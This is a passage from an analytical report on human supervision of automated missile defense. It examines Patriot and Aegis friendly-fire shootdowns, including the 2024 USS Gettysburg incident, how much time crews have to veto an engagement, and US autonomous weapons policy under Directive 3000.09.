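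Similarly, the team explained why mistakes were likely across the force, but not why they happened in those two batteries. Nearly all the causes it identified applied to Patriot crews in general, yet only some crews fired at friendly aircraft. The officers who did not fire on the second F/A-18 had more time.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the missile track in the F/A-18 case was false and resulted from electromagnetic interference with the radar, which supports part of Postol's theory. If Hawley is right, even a well-trained crew that checked the track's speed might have been misled.

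The evidence comes from one retrospective case study without a control group. The team started from two accidents and looked for what had gone wrong, so they could easily have given too much weight to conditions that were also present when nothing went wrong. They had access to classified reports, so they knew more than outside critics, but outsiders cannot check much of what they relied on.

Hawley was not neutral either, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that a warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything. The published version dates from 2005, after the shootdowns, so it cannot confirm what he wrote in 1992. But *Research Directions for Humans In Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) does show that he was working on the problem almost a decade before the war.

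Despite these limits, the main argument, that poor training can make human control largely nominal, is plausible and has good support. The boards of inquiry, the Defense Science Board and the Pentagon's test office all found that crews needed better training, and laboratory experiments show that people often accept wrong recommendations from automation. How often poor training has this effect, and how much the problem would shrink with better training, remains unknown.

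Hawley became less confident that training could solve the problem. In 2004 his team recommended more expert crews. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, because people are poor at staying alert and keeping track of a situation while a machine handles it.

The Army could test the claim in its simulators by running the same air battles, including some false missile tracks, with the software alone, with ordinary crews, and with crews that had completed a long course of deliberate practice. The researchers would need to count both the friendly aircraft engaged and the real missiles missed, since a crew that never fired would make no friendly-fire errors.

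## 2024: An Aegis cruiser fires on friendly jets

Critics of Patriot often pointed to the Navy as better at handling automation. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre wrote that the Army taught its crews to trust Patriot, while Navy crews tailored the rules in Aegis to each mission and kept firm human control. Kahn and colleagues made a similar comparison in their November 2024 report on automation bias, a month before an Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter.

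### Similar machines, different habits

Kahn and colleagues first showed that Aegis and Patriot offer much the same choices. An Aegis crew can activate Auto SM, in which the software picks out threatening targets and people fire, or Auto-Special, in which the software fires at targets that meet set conditions unless someone stops it. These settings correspond to Patriot's semiautomatic and automatic modes. Both systems can also identify tracks by themselves.

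The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and crews trained with rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised having as many air units as possible check a contact that did not reply.

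The evidence for this comparison is uneven. The Army evidence comes largely from inquiries into real mistakes, while the Navy evidence comes from staffing and manuals, which show how the Navy wants its crews to behave. The 1991 manual is also less cautious than it first seems. It includes the instruction that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." It also calls for training until sailors' actions are "almost second nature", which is similar to the drills that the Army's boards of inquiry criticized. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that human control had not prevented the Vincennes disaster.

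### The night of the shootdown

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the strike group around the carrier Harry S. Truman. The group was in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Navy released a 152-page investigation of the incident a year later. The table mostly follows the account in Air Force Times, which uses Greenwich time, but it was already December 22 in the Red Sea when the Gettysburg fired.

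| Time, December 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Jets take off to strike Houthi targets |
| About 6 p.m. | Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, goes down |
| Just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 returns |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires a missile at each of two returning F/A-18s and hits the first |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly markings on a supposed missile; someone calls by radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
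| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The confusion began before takeoff. The group's air and missile defense commander had not fully approved the air wing's air-defense briefing, and some units never received it. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, so the Navy reassigned some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. This surprised the captain of the Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern.

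As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser was also recovering its own helicopter, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the crew had to keep the ship's radar coverage reduced for that landing until shortly before the engagements. The radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

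Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier then showed up as "unknown" aboard the cruiser, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet was a tanker that had just refueled the second. Its two crew members saw the missile launch and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected, and both survived. The second crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

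### Faulty equipment that the watch thought was working

The Gettysburg had had trouble with Link 16 and IFF for weeks. Its IFF display sometimes showed old data, failed to show replies in the encrypted military mode, or did not match replies to the right tracks. The strike group had done almost nothing about these faults, and the sailors on watch that night did not know that the IFF system was faulty. According to Air Force Times, investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were sound, and distractions on the watch.

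On the screen, these jets looked like Track 214, the imagined fighter with a broken transponder. But here the fault was at least partly in the ship, so a friendly aircraft could reply correctly and still appear not to have replied.

A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the IFF system is faulty, so it mattered that the watch did not know about the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound system shows replies from 95% of friendly jets. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 20 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet. An officer who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 95% sure that the track is a missile. If a fault hides half of the replies, a missing reply is only about twice as likely with a missile, and the officer should be about 66% sure. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed would have made a missile seem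 even more likely.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the software problem in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025. Before any missile shot, he wrote, the system automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge, and it will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. This safeguard works only if the system receives the reply. Eyer's sources said the software had been delaying these replies, along with the positions and identities that friendly aircraft send over Link 16 and reports from electronic-warfare operators. They also said the Navy had delivered the software with these faults without telling the ship.

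Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and did not name his sources, so his account needs some caution. The investigation later confirmed that the ship had problems with IFF and Link 16 position reports. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis problems.

The software fault cannot be a complete explanation. More than 30 Navy surface ships took part in the fighting around that time, and many of their crews defended themselves without shooting down a friendly jet.

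### What the investigators blamed

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information he could have used. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information center was "unable to help him regain it". He had no control over some of the earlier decisions that had limited his choices.

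The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide "forceful backup". In the Navy, that means a subordinate who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until someone corrects it.

Eyer gives three examples of backup that failed. One operator on the Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but the crew lost the identification when the radar picked the jet up again. Another recognized the jet from its radar signals and seems to have reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, so the report stayed in the computer. On the carrier, someone said over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough.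 If these accounts are accurate, three people had correctly identified the jet, but the information did not reach the person who needed it.

The second example shows the risk of replacing speech with data. A drop in spoken sensor data, which looked like an improvement in the Navy's display experiments of the 1990s, is an improvement only while the data arrive. If a report sent by pressing a button doesn't arrive, the sailor who sent it may think that everyone knows, and nobody hears that it is missing.

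Investigators also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This is close to automation bias, although the crew does not seem to have followed a recommendation to fire. They trusted the computers' picture of the situation, including what it left out.

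The ships had also trained together very little. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group, and it had arrived in the Red Sea days earlier. One strike group official said their two-day group exercise had left no time to try something, fail and try again. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training as a contributing cause, along with weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

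### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's admiral supervised the Gettysburg through what the Navy calls command by negation. The cruiser could fight the air battle on its own authority unless the admiral, or the battle watch captain acting for the admiral, stepped in. This arrangement resembles Patriot's automatic mode, except that the supervisors were watching a human crew.

The battle watch captain gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Most of that delay could not have affected the second jet, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. But the third jet was still in danger. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

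An order to stop firing might not have been enough. The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. A veto works only if someone recognizes the mistake, has time to act, and can reach the people firing.

### How far does the blame go?

In the public report, the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. Many of the investigators' conclusions are also missing, and Breaking Defense found the report the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released that day. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The captain of the Gettysburg left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the public report does not show whether the Navy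 fired him.

Eyer had warned that the Navy might blame one captain and avoid harder questions about software and readiness. He claimed that the Gettysburg had performed poorly in training before deployment, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers. The published findings partly address his concern. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and proficiency.

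Investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. That criticism is fair for the IFF failures his sailors had already seen, but less fair for any software faults the Navy had not told the ship about. The redactions make it difficult to judge how much he knew.

### What is left of the comparison

The shootdown had a lot in common with the 2003 loss of the British Tornado, even though that incident involved Patriot rather than Aegis.

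| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Gettysburg and the F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| What the jet was doing | Descending toward its base | Approaching its carrier |
| IFF | No reply, probably because of a power failure in the aircraft | Faults in the ship's system |
| Data link | None; the equipment had not arrived | Degraded for weeks and out for three hours that evening |
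| Latest real attack | The day before | The same night |

The Navy's greater reliance on people did not prevent this mistake. The captain decided to fire, so the Gettysburg had a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. Hawley's standard of positive human control is harder to meet, because it requires a decision based on conscious problem solving. The captain may well have been trying to solve the problem, but he had a wrong count of the aircraft in the air and an IFF system he should not have trusted.

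Newer equipment did not prevent the shootdown either. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg's Aegis as one of the most modern in service, with far better networking than the Vincennes had. The Vincennes crew misread correct altitude data, whereas the Gettysburg's data were incomplete. A system that combines information from many sources can make such a gap harder to notice. In the four-stage model of automation, people still controlled the decision and the action, but they relied heavily on computers to acquire and analyze information, the first two stages.

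A method of control has to be judged partly by how often tired crews with faulty equipment manage to follow it. Navy officials said that key members of the crew had not carried out the steps that would have prevented the launch, and the Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. The officials' account is a reasonable defense of the Navy's procedures, but much the same defense could be made of Patriot in 2003, when better training and a working data link might also have saved the aircraft.

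One shootdown cannot show which service's approach is safer. Judging that would require knowing how many friendly flights came within range of each system, how many real attacks there were, and how many mistakes crews caught before firing. The comparison still usefully describes how two organizations set up similar machines, but the Gettysburg shootdown makes it much weaker evidence that keeping the firing decision with people protects against a false picture.

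### A caution about Kuwait

In a more recent case, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses. Many readers would take this to mean missile batteries on the ground, and could easily mistake the case for further evidence about missile crews.

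The Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. The War Zone could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), but thought the damage to one jet and the survival of every crew were consistent with small air-to-air missiles. There seems to be no final public finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated in September 2026 or later, lists the cause only as friendly fire. If the newspaper's sources are right, a fighter pilot made the mistake, and the incident reveals little about how people supervise an automated missile system.

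The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. CENTCOM has preliminarily found that another US aircraft targeted it by mistake, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

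## How many seconds a crew has to stop an engagement

The strike group around the Gettysburg did not give a stop order in time. The time available to give one depends mostly on distances and speeds, so designers and commanders can estimate it before a battle.

### The calculation

A crew can hold fire until the interceptor has to leave if it is to hit the target far enough away. The time for a human decision is therefore

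decision time = (detection range − launch range) ÷ target speed − machine time.

Detection range is the target's distance when the radar first picks it up, and launch range is its distance when the interceptor must launch. Machine time covers forming a track and launching the interceptor. Hyer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists similar quantities for modeling a ship's defenses.

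The curve of the Earth at first hides a missile skimming the sea toward a ship. The radar horizon in kilometers is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in meters. A radar at 20 meters can therefore detect a missile at 5 meters from about 28 km away.

Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile 5 km from the ship with an interceptor that flies at 800 meters per second. The interceptor takes 6.25 seconds to get there, and the missile keeps coming during that time.

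| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 27.6 km | 27.6 km |
| Distance when the interceptor must leave | 6.9 km | 10.3 km |
| Time between those two points | 69 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time left after 11 seconds for tracking and launch | 58 seconds | 9 seconds |

These assumptions are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship or missile. They are also generous, because they have the radar detecting the missile at the horizon and the interceptor reaching full speed immediately.

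The crew's time depends heavily on how far away it wants to hit the missile and how early it learns of it. If the crew wants to hit the missile at 10 km instead of 5, it has 35 seconds for the slower missile and none for the faster one, because the interceptor would have to launch before the machine was ready. If a radar plane reported the missile at 100 km, the crew would have about five minutes for the slower missile and a minute and a half for the faster one. A working data link can therefore give a crew far more time than working faster at the console.

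The crew's time also depends on the mode. In semiautomatic mode, the crew has 58 seconds to approve a shot at the slower missile. In automatic mode, the software could launch after 11 seconds, and the crew gets the remaining time only if someone has set the software to wait, as with Patriot's override setting.

If the weapon allows an abort in flight, the crew can still stop the engagement until the interceptor reaches its target. An interceptor launched after 11 seconds would meet the slower missile 22 seconds later and the faster one 11 seconds later.

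### Timelines in published accounts

Other published timelines cover different parts of an engagement, so a short timeline does not always mean a person has to decide that fast.

| Case | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship ballistic missile, USS Mason | 9 to 15 seconds | The captain's decision |
| Close-in weapons in automatic mode | About 6 seconds | The machine's response, from detection to engagement |
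| Hypersonic missile detected by an Aegis radar | About 91 seconds | Detection to the missile's arrival, including 17 decisions |

In a 2024 television report, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a destroyer captain said the crew could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived. Other steps take up most of that time, leaving the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. The captain considered this enough for a proficient crew to engage, but did not say whether it was enough to recognize a false track.

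The six-second figure comes from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which catalogs 28 air defense systems. It is the reported response time of several short-range weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. Such weapons are often a ship's last resort. Another destroyer, about 100 miles from the Mason, used its close-in gun on a cruise missile that was a mile away. At 300 meters per second, a missile covers that mile in a little over five seconds.

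The third case is a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) broke an engagement into 17 steps and divided the 91 seconds before the missile arrives equally among them, or about five seconds each. They did not measure anyone making these decisions. The interceptor's flight time would also have to come out of the 91 seconds.

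Jones and colleagues then tried a slower case that gave the defenders 9.7 minutes. They first chose how much to automate each step by how much harm a mistake could do, and kept people in the riskiest decisions. They estimated that the defenders would run out of time, and concluded that a faster defense would probably require commanders to accept more risk from automation. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a person needs about three and a half minutes for each unaided step, a figure they got by dividing up the time available in an even slower case.

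When defenders want more than one shot, a pause before a launch means that interceptor meets the missile closer to them. In a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a ship detects a missile flying at the speed of sound 56 km away and launches an equally fast interceptor 10 seconds later. The two meet 26 km from the ship. A second interceptor, launched five seconds after the first, would meet the missile at 25 km.

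If the crew took another 30 seconds to check the target, the first intercept would move in to about 21 km, which still leaves room for another attempt. Against a missile three times as fast, the same delay would move the first intercept from about 11 km to less than 4 km.

### How long people take

People can react to a simple signal within these limits. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students responded to true alerts in about 0.4 seconds when the aid was perfect and 1.7 seconds when it often gave false alarms. But they only had to read one gauge and press a key.

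In the best measurements from an air-defense simulation, the times are much longer. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) describes tests of Army crews in a command van that assigned targets to Hawk and Hercules missile batteries. Three crews, each with an officer and two enlisted operators, worked through simulated raids on six consecutive nights in 1975. One operator identified aircraft at one console, and a second console was for assigning a battery to each hostile aircraft.

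On average, the crews took 57 seconds to identify a friendly aircraft and 208 seconds to identify a hostile one and assign a battery to it. The 57 seconds would use up almost the entire window for the slower sea-skimming missile. Yet the operators simply waited for a symbol to change, selected the track and pressed switches that revealed whether it was friendly, without having to weigh conflicting evidence.

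These times are a poor estimate of how fast a modern crew could react to one urgent missile. The equipment was a prototype, the crews had only about three weeks to learn it, and they were handling many aircraft at once. The times do show that a task can take a minute at a busy console even when the judgment is trivial.

In a complete veto, someone notices a doubtful label, checks another source and stops the launch. Measurements of how long this takes are hard to find, and Jones and colleagues listed human decision times as a subject for future work.

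*Establishing Human Performance (Decision Making) and Natural Environment Consistency* (Blake and Hummel, 2004) describes Navy simulations that tested whether a ship could destroy every missile in a raid. The simulations ran the ship's systems in fully automated mode with no human operators, so they could not measure whether a crew would have time to stop a mistaken shot. The Navy planned to add an operator for electronic-warfare equipment that could not run by itself.

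### Several tracks at once

If four of the slower missiles appear together and one person has to check them all, that person has 14.5 seconds for each track instead of 58. With four of the faster missiles, the time is just over two seconds each.

Missiles that arrive in a stream are easier to handle at first. If a new track appears every five seconds and each check takes 10 seconds, the operator finishes the first check with 48 seconds to spare, but falls five seconds further behind with each new track and finishes the eleventh check too late. More operators would help, as long as they do not all need the same officer's approval.

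Dividing the available time by the number of tracks probably overstates how long a crew has for each one, because people also lose time switching between tracks and deciding which to check first. In Jorgensen and Strub's experiment, the time to identify an aircraft rose by about two seconds for each aircraft added to the raid. Operators doing the assignment task slowed down more. They already seemed overloaded with eight aircraft, and with 16 they took an average of 176 seconds for each one.

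In the largest raids, assignment time fell again, to about 100 seconds, but the crews did not seem to be coping better. They completed assignments for only about 49% of the aircraft they had identified, compared with about 70% in smaller raids. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the crews had switched to faster but poorer ways of choosing a battery.

### Is the veto only nominal?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defense has in some situations become meaningless, because people have too little time and understand too little of what the machine is doing. They describe five levels of control, from a person who deliberates about each target to a machine that attacks without human involvement. The level just before full automation is a "time-restricted veto". They argue that requiring human approval can amount to the same thing in practice, because an operator who has seconds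 to answer can do little except accept or refuse the machine's choice.

Hawley, drawing on experience with Patriot, similarly says that officials describe a system as under positive human control even if that means little more than "a warm body" at the console. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers who do not know how to automate something hand control back to a person, who may have "zero chance of success".

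The argument is strong for the nine-second case, because even an operator who reacts at once has little time to ask another ship about the track. But Bode and Watts take much of their evidence from five shootdowns, including those of civilian airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and they chose these cases because something had gone wrong. Such cases can show how a veto fails, but not how often crews use one successfully. In 2003, two Patriot crews held fire on false missile tracks, one of them after checking the flight data.

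The Vincennes also fits the argument badly, because its crew had enough time and failed to use it. They had about four minutes, controlled the decision to fire and had the correct altitude on their consoles. A shortage of time can make a veto meaningless, but more time would have helped this crew only if someone had used it to check the altitude.

### Judgment exercised earlier

People also exercise control before the missile appears, by choosing modes, zones and rules. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that in the six to nine hours before the destroyer Stockdale came under attack, its crew used analysis from shore at least three times to adjust the radar and their tactics, which they could not have done in the last nine seconds.

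Some experimental evidence supports giving operators this kind of influence. In *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, people supervised a system that applied stored rules to events as they happened. They performed better when they could write their own rules, whichever display they used. Displays that directed their attention to the most critical cases made them worse at handling less critical but still important ones.

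Rules set in advance can also protect friendly aircraft when people are too slow. If the software is barred from firing on anything inside a return corridor, the protection works in a fraction of a second. But the people who draw the corridor are deciding for a whole class of aircraft and cannot know which one will stray from it. The rule reduces the number of aircraft that need a veto, but Track 214, the imagined fighter with a broken transponder, still needed one because it was outside its corridor when the software labeled it hostile.

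Bode and Watts insist that limits on targets, places and times should not outweigh human control at the moment of attack. This seems right when a crew is supposed to catch exceptions. When no one can catch them in time, the officers who set the limits and turned on automatic mode have made the last real human decision, and saying that the operator has a veto is misleading.

### When delay also kills

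The case for automatic fire is that a crew can lose its ship while it checks a target. According to Station HYPO, the first missile that hit the Stark took about two minutes to arrive after an Iraqi pilot launched it from 22.5 nautical miles away. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant ship. With a minute left, the tactical action officer ordered the close-in gun to standby, but it never fired.

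An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes an automated defense less effective, and that an illusion of control can distract people from better safeguards. Hawley is pessimistic about supervision but accepts automatic operation against many ballistic missiles arriving at once. In such an attack, operators who distrust the system too much could prevent it from working fast enough.

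The Stark case is good evidence for automatic fire at a missile in its last minute of flight. It is weaker evidence for automatic fire at an approaching aircraft, because hundreds of Iraqi flights had passed American ships harmlessly. A rule that allows automatic fire only at missiles requires software that can recognize them correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified the British Tornado as a missile. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, it reported a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor fired at it hit the jet instead. The Gettysburg's crew also mistook two jets for missiles.

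Whether a check is worth the delay depends on several chances and costs. A crew should hold fire to check if

P(friendly) × P(check reveals it) × cost of shooting down a friend

is greater than

P(missile) × loss in the chance of stopping it × cost of being hit.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, only 18% of missile alerts are true, and that a hit on the ship would be 20 times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft. The check has a 50% chance of identifying a friendly aircraft, but waiting for it lowers the chance of stopping a real missile by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.82 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.41, and the expected harm from waiting is 0.18 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.36, so the check is just worth making.

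If the check only consults the same radar again and has a 10% chance of revealing a friend, the first product falls to 0.08 and the crew should fire. The crew should also fire if waiting lowers the chance of stopping a missile by 50 percentage points, which raises the second product to 1.8. Delay does lead to deaths, but this justifies automatic fire only where a check would be too slow or would reveal too little.

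Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose that the system normally wait for consent. It would act without consent, unless stopped, only when almost no time remained. They also want it to warn operators when it is compensating for a problem, before the automation fails. Someone would still have to decide in advance where "almost no time" begins, and Cowen and Williams do not give a number.

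### What a meaningful veto would require

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. They also want operators to be able to abort an attack. These conditions describe a capable supervisor, but an engineer or commander also needs a criterion to check at a particular console.

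One such test is whether the operator has an independent cue, meaning evidence that does not come from the sensor and software that may be wrong. A second battery with the same radar adds little, but a camera may add more. Bode and Watts quote the Crotale system's manufacturer as saying that an infrared camera lets the operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. That is a sales claim, and a camera needs a clear view, but it does provide the kind of independent evidence the operator needs.

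The operator also needs enough time to use the cue. If we guess that it takes two seconds to notice a problem, 10 to check the cue and three to stop the launch, the total is 15 seconds. That would fit easily into the 58-second case for one track, but not into the nine-second one, and it would take up all of the longest time that the Mason's captain described. Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by shortening the window in a simulator until crews stopped correct and mistaken engagements equally often. In a shorter window, the veto would no longer selectively protect friendly aircraft.

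A crew should be able to stop an engagement with a single practiced action, both before launch and while the interceptor is in flight. The control should be within reach of the person who decides. In Jorgensen and Strub's experiment, assigning a battery took an average of 131 seconds when the officer directed the operators from behind and 92 seconds when the officer sat at the console. An order to stop follows the same path as an order to fire, so it would probably be delayed in the same way.

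Operators should not have to fear punishment for a reasonable decision to stop an engagement. After the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral Crowe told Congress that a captain's first responsibility was to the safety of the ship and crew. An officer who hears this may conclude that holding fire is riskier than firing, both for the ship and for the officer's career.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, given how the Army had trained its crews. Commanders can reasonably hold an officer responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but if they judge decisions only by their outcomes, an officer with nine seconds and one doubtful symbol will be blamed for every wrong guess.

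## 2012 to 2026: Autonomous weapons policy and AI decision aids

The main American policy on how much control people must keep over automated weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its first version (2012) came out nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. It doesn't mention Patriot or Aegis or cite any accident inquiry, so their influence on it must be partly inferred. But it contains an allowance that closely fits both systems, and several of its requirements match problems investigators had found in Patriot. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, later wrote about the shootdowns in *Army of None*.

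### The allowance for supervised defense

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semiautomatic mode. An autonomous weapon that an operator can override is "human-supervised" but still autonomous under the directive.

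Under the 2012 rules, three senior officials had to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons did not need this review if they defended a crewed base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which threats arrive very quickly or in large numbers. These supervised weapons could not select people as targets.

This broad allowance does not distinguish a missile from a crewed aircraft, since both are objects, and it sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene. Designers only have to give the operator a way to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot probably meets that definition even with an override time of zero, because its operators can still abort the interceptor in flight.

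The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. The judgment standard has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

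In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The directive's general rules on testing, displays and training were more important for air-defense crews because they also apply to exempt weapons.

### Which rules answer Patriot's problems?

The table matches each of four problems in Patriot with the closest requirement in either version of the directive. The second version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

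| Problem seen in Patriot | Closest requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crews did not know that the software misclassified tracks | Training must help operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions (2012) | How long training should last, and how well a crew must perform |
| An order to ready the launchers led to an automatic launch | Controls must be easy to understand, for example by showing what the operator must do and what the system will do (2023) | Whether operators must show that they understand the controls under pressure |
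| Testers treated soldiers' mistakes as separate from the system's performance | "Failure" includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines (2012) | Who has to correct a fault in training |
| Developers did not fully correct known software errors | Before a weapon enters service, senior reviewers check that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior (2023) | Supervised air defenses skip this review |

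The directive's definition of failure improves on the old practice. If a display misleads a crew into shooting down a friendly aircraft, the directive counts this as a system failure, even if all the equipment worked as designed. The 2023 version adds that reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. In signal detection terms, designers cannot satisfy the directive just by setting an extremely strict criterion for firing.

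The training rules seem to have changed less in practice. The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the system can do and how to use it with appropriate judgment, but the value of that certification depends on the standard operators must meet. Five years after the first directive, Hawley found that Patriot training was not much longer than before.

The Gettysburg shootdown shows a similar gap between policy and practice. The 2023 directive requires displays to give "transparent feedback on system status", but the sailors on watch in December 2024 did not know that their IFF system was faulty.

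### What changed in 2023

A Pentagon official called the second version "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of Defense. This fits the basic approach, but some changes affect air defense.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What a supervised weapon may defend without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms, the latter with onboard weapons | Also these sites when the weapon is elsewhere on a network, and uncrewed vehicles on operations |
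| Targets it may select | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment and other objects |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant conditions |
| Understanding the technology | Operators must understand the displays and controls | Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the technology and explain it |
| AI | No specific rules | AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and pass tests of its robustness |

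The first change brings the text closer to how Aegis ships work. A cruiser defending a carrier several miles away is not strictly providing "onboard defense", but the 2023 wording clearly covers it. Under that wording, the people at risk from an attack, the weapon and its supervisor may all be in different places. A supervisor who gets all their information from the network may find it harder to get an independent cue when that information is wrong.

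The new version also defines "specific target group", which the first left undefined. The term covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. An officer who approves an attack on four tracked fighters has therefore selected targets. If the officer instead lets the software attack any fighter of that type, the officer has not selected targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

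Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving "appropriate" undefined and for replacing "shall", which indicates a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official said the change only followed the department's style guide. The first version already used "will" for some important requirements, including testing, so the change is probably less significant than it looks.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of "unintended engagement". The new definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, while the 2012 definition required damage. The missile that passed just behind the second F/A-18 near the Gettysburg damaged nothing, so it would be hard to count as an unintended engagement under the 2012 definition.

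### The 2026 order for an update

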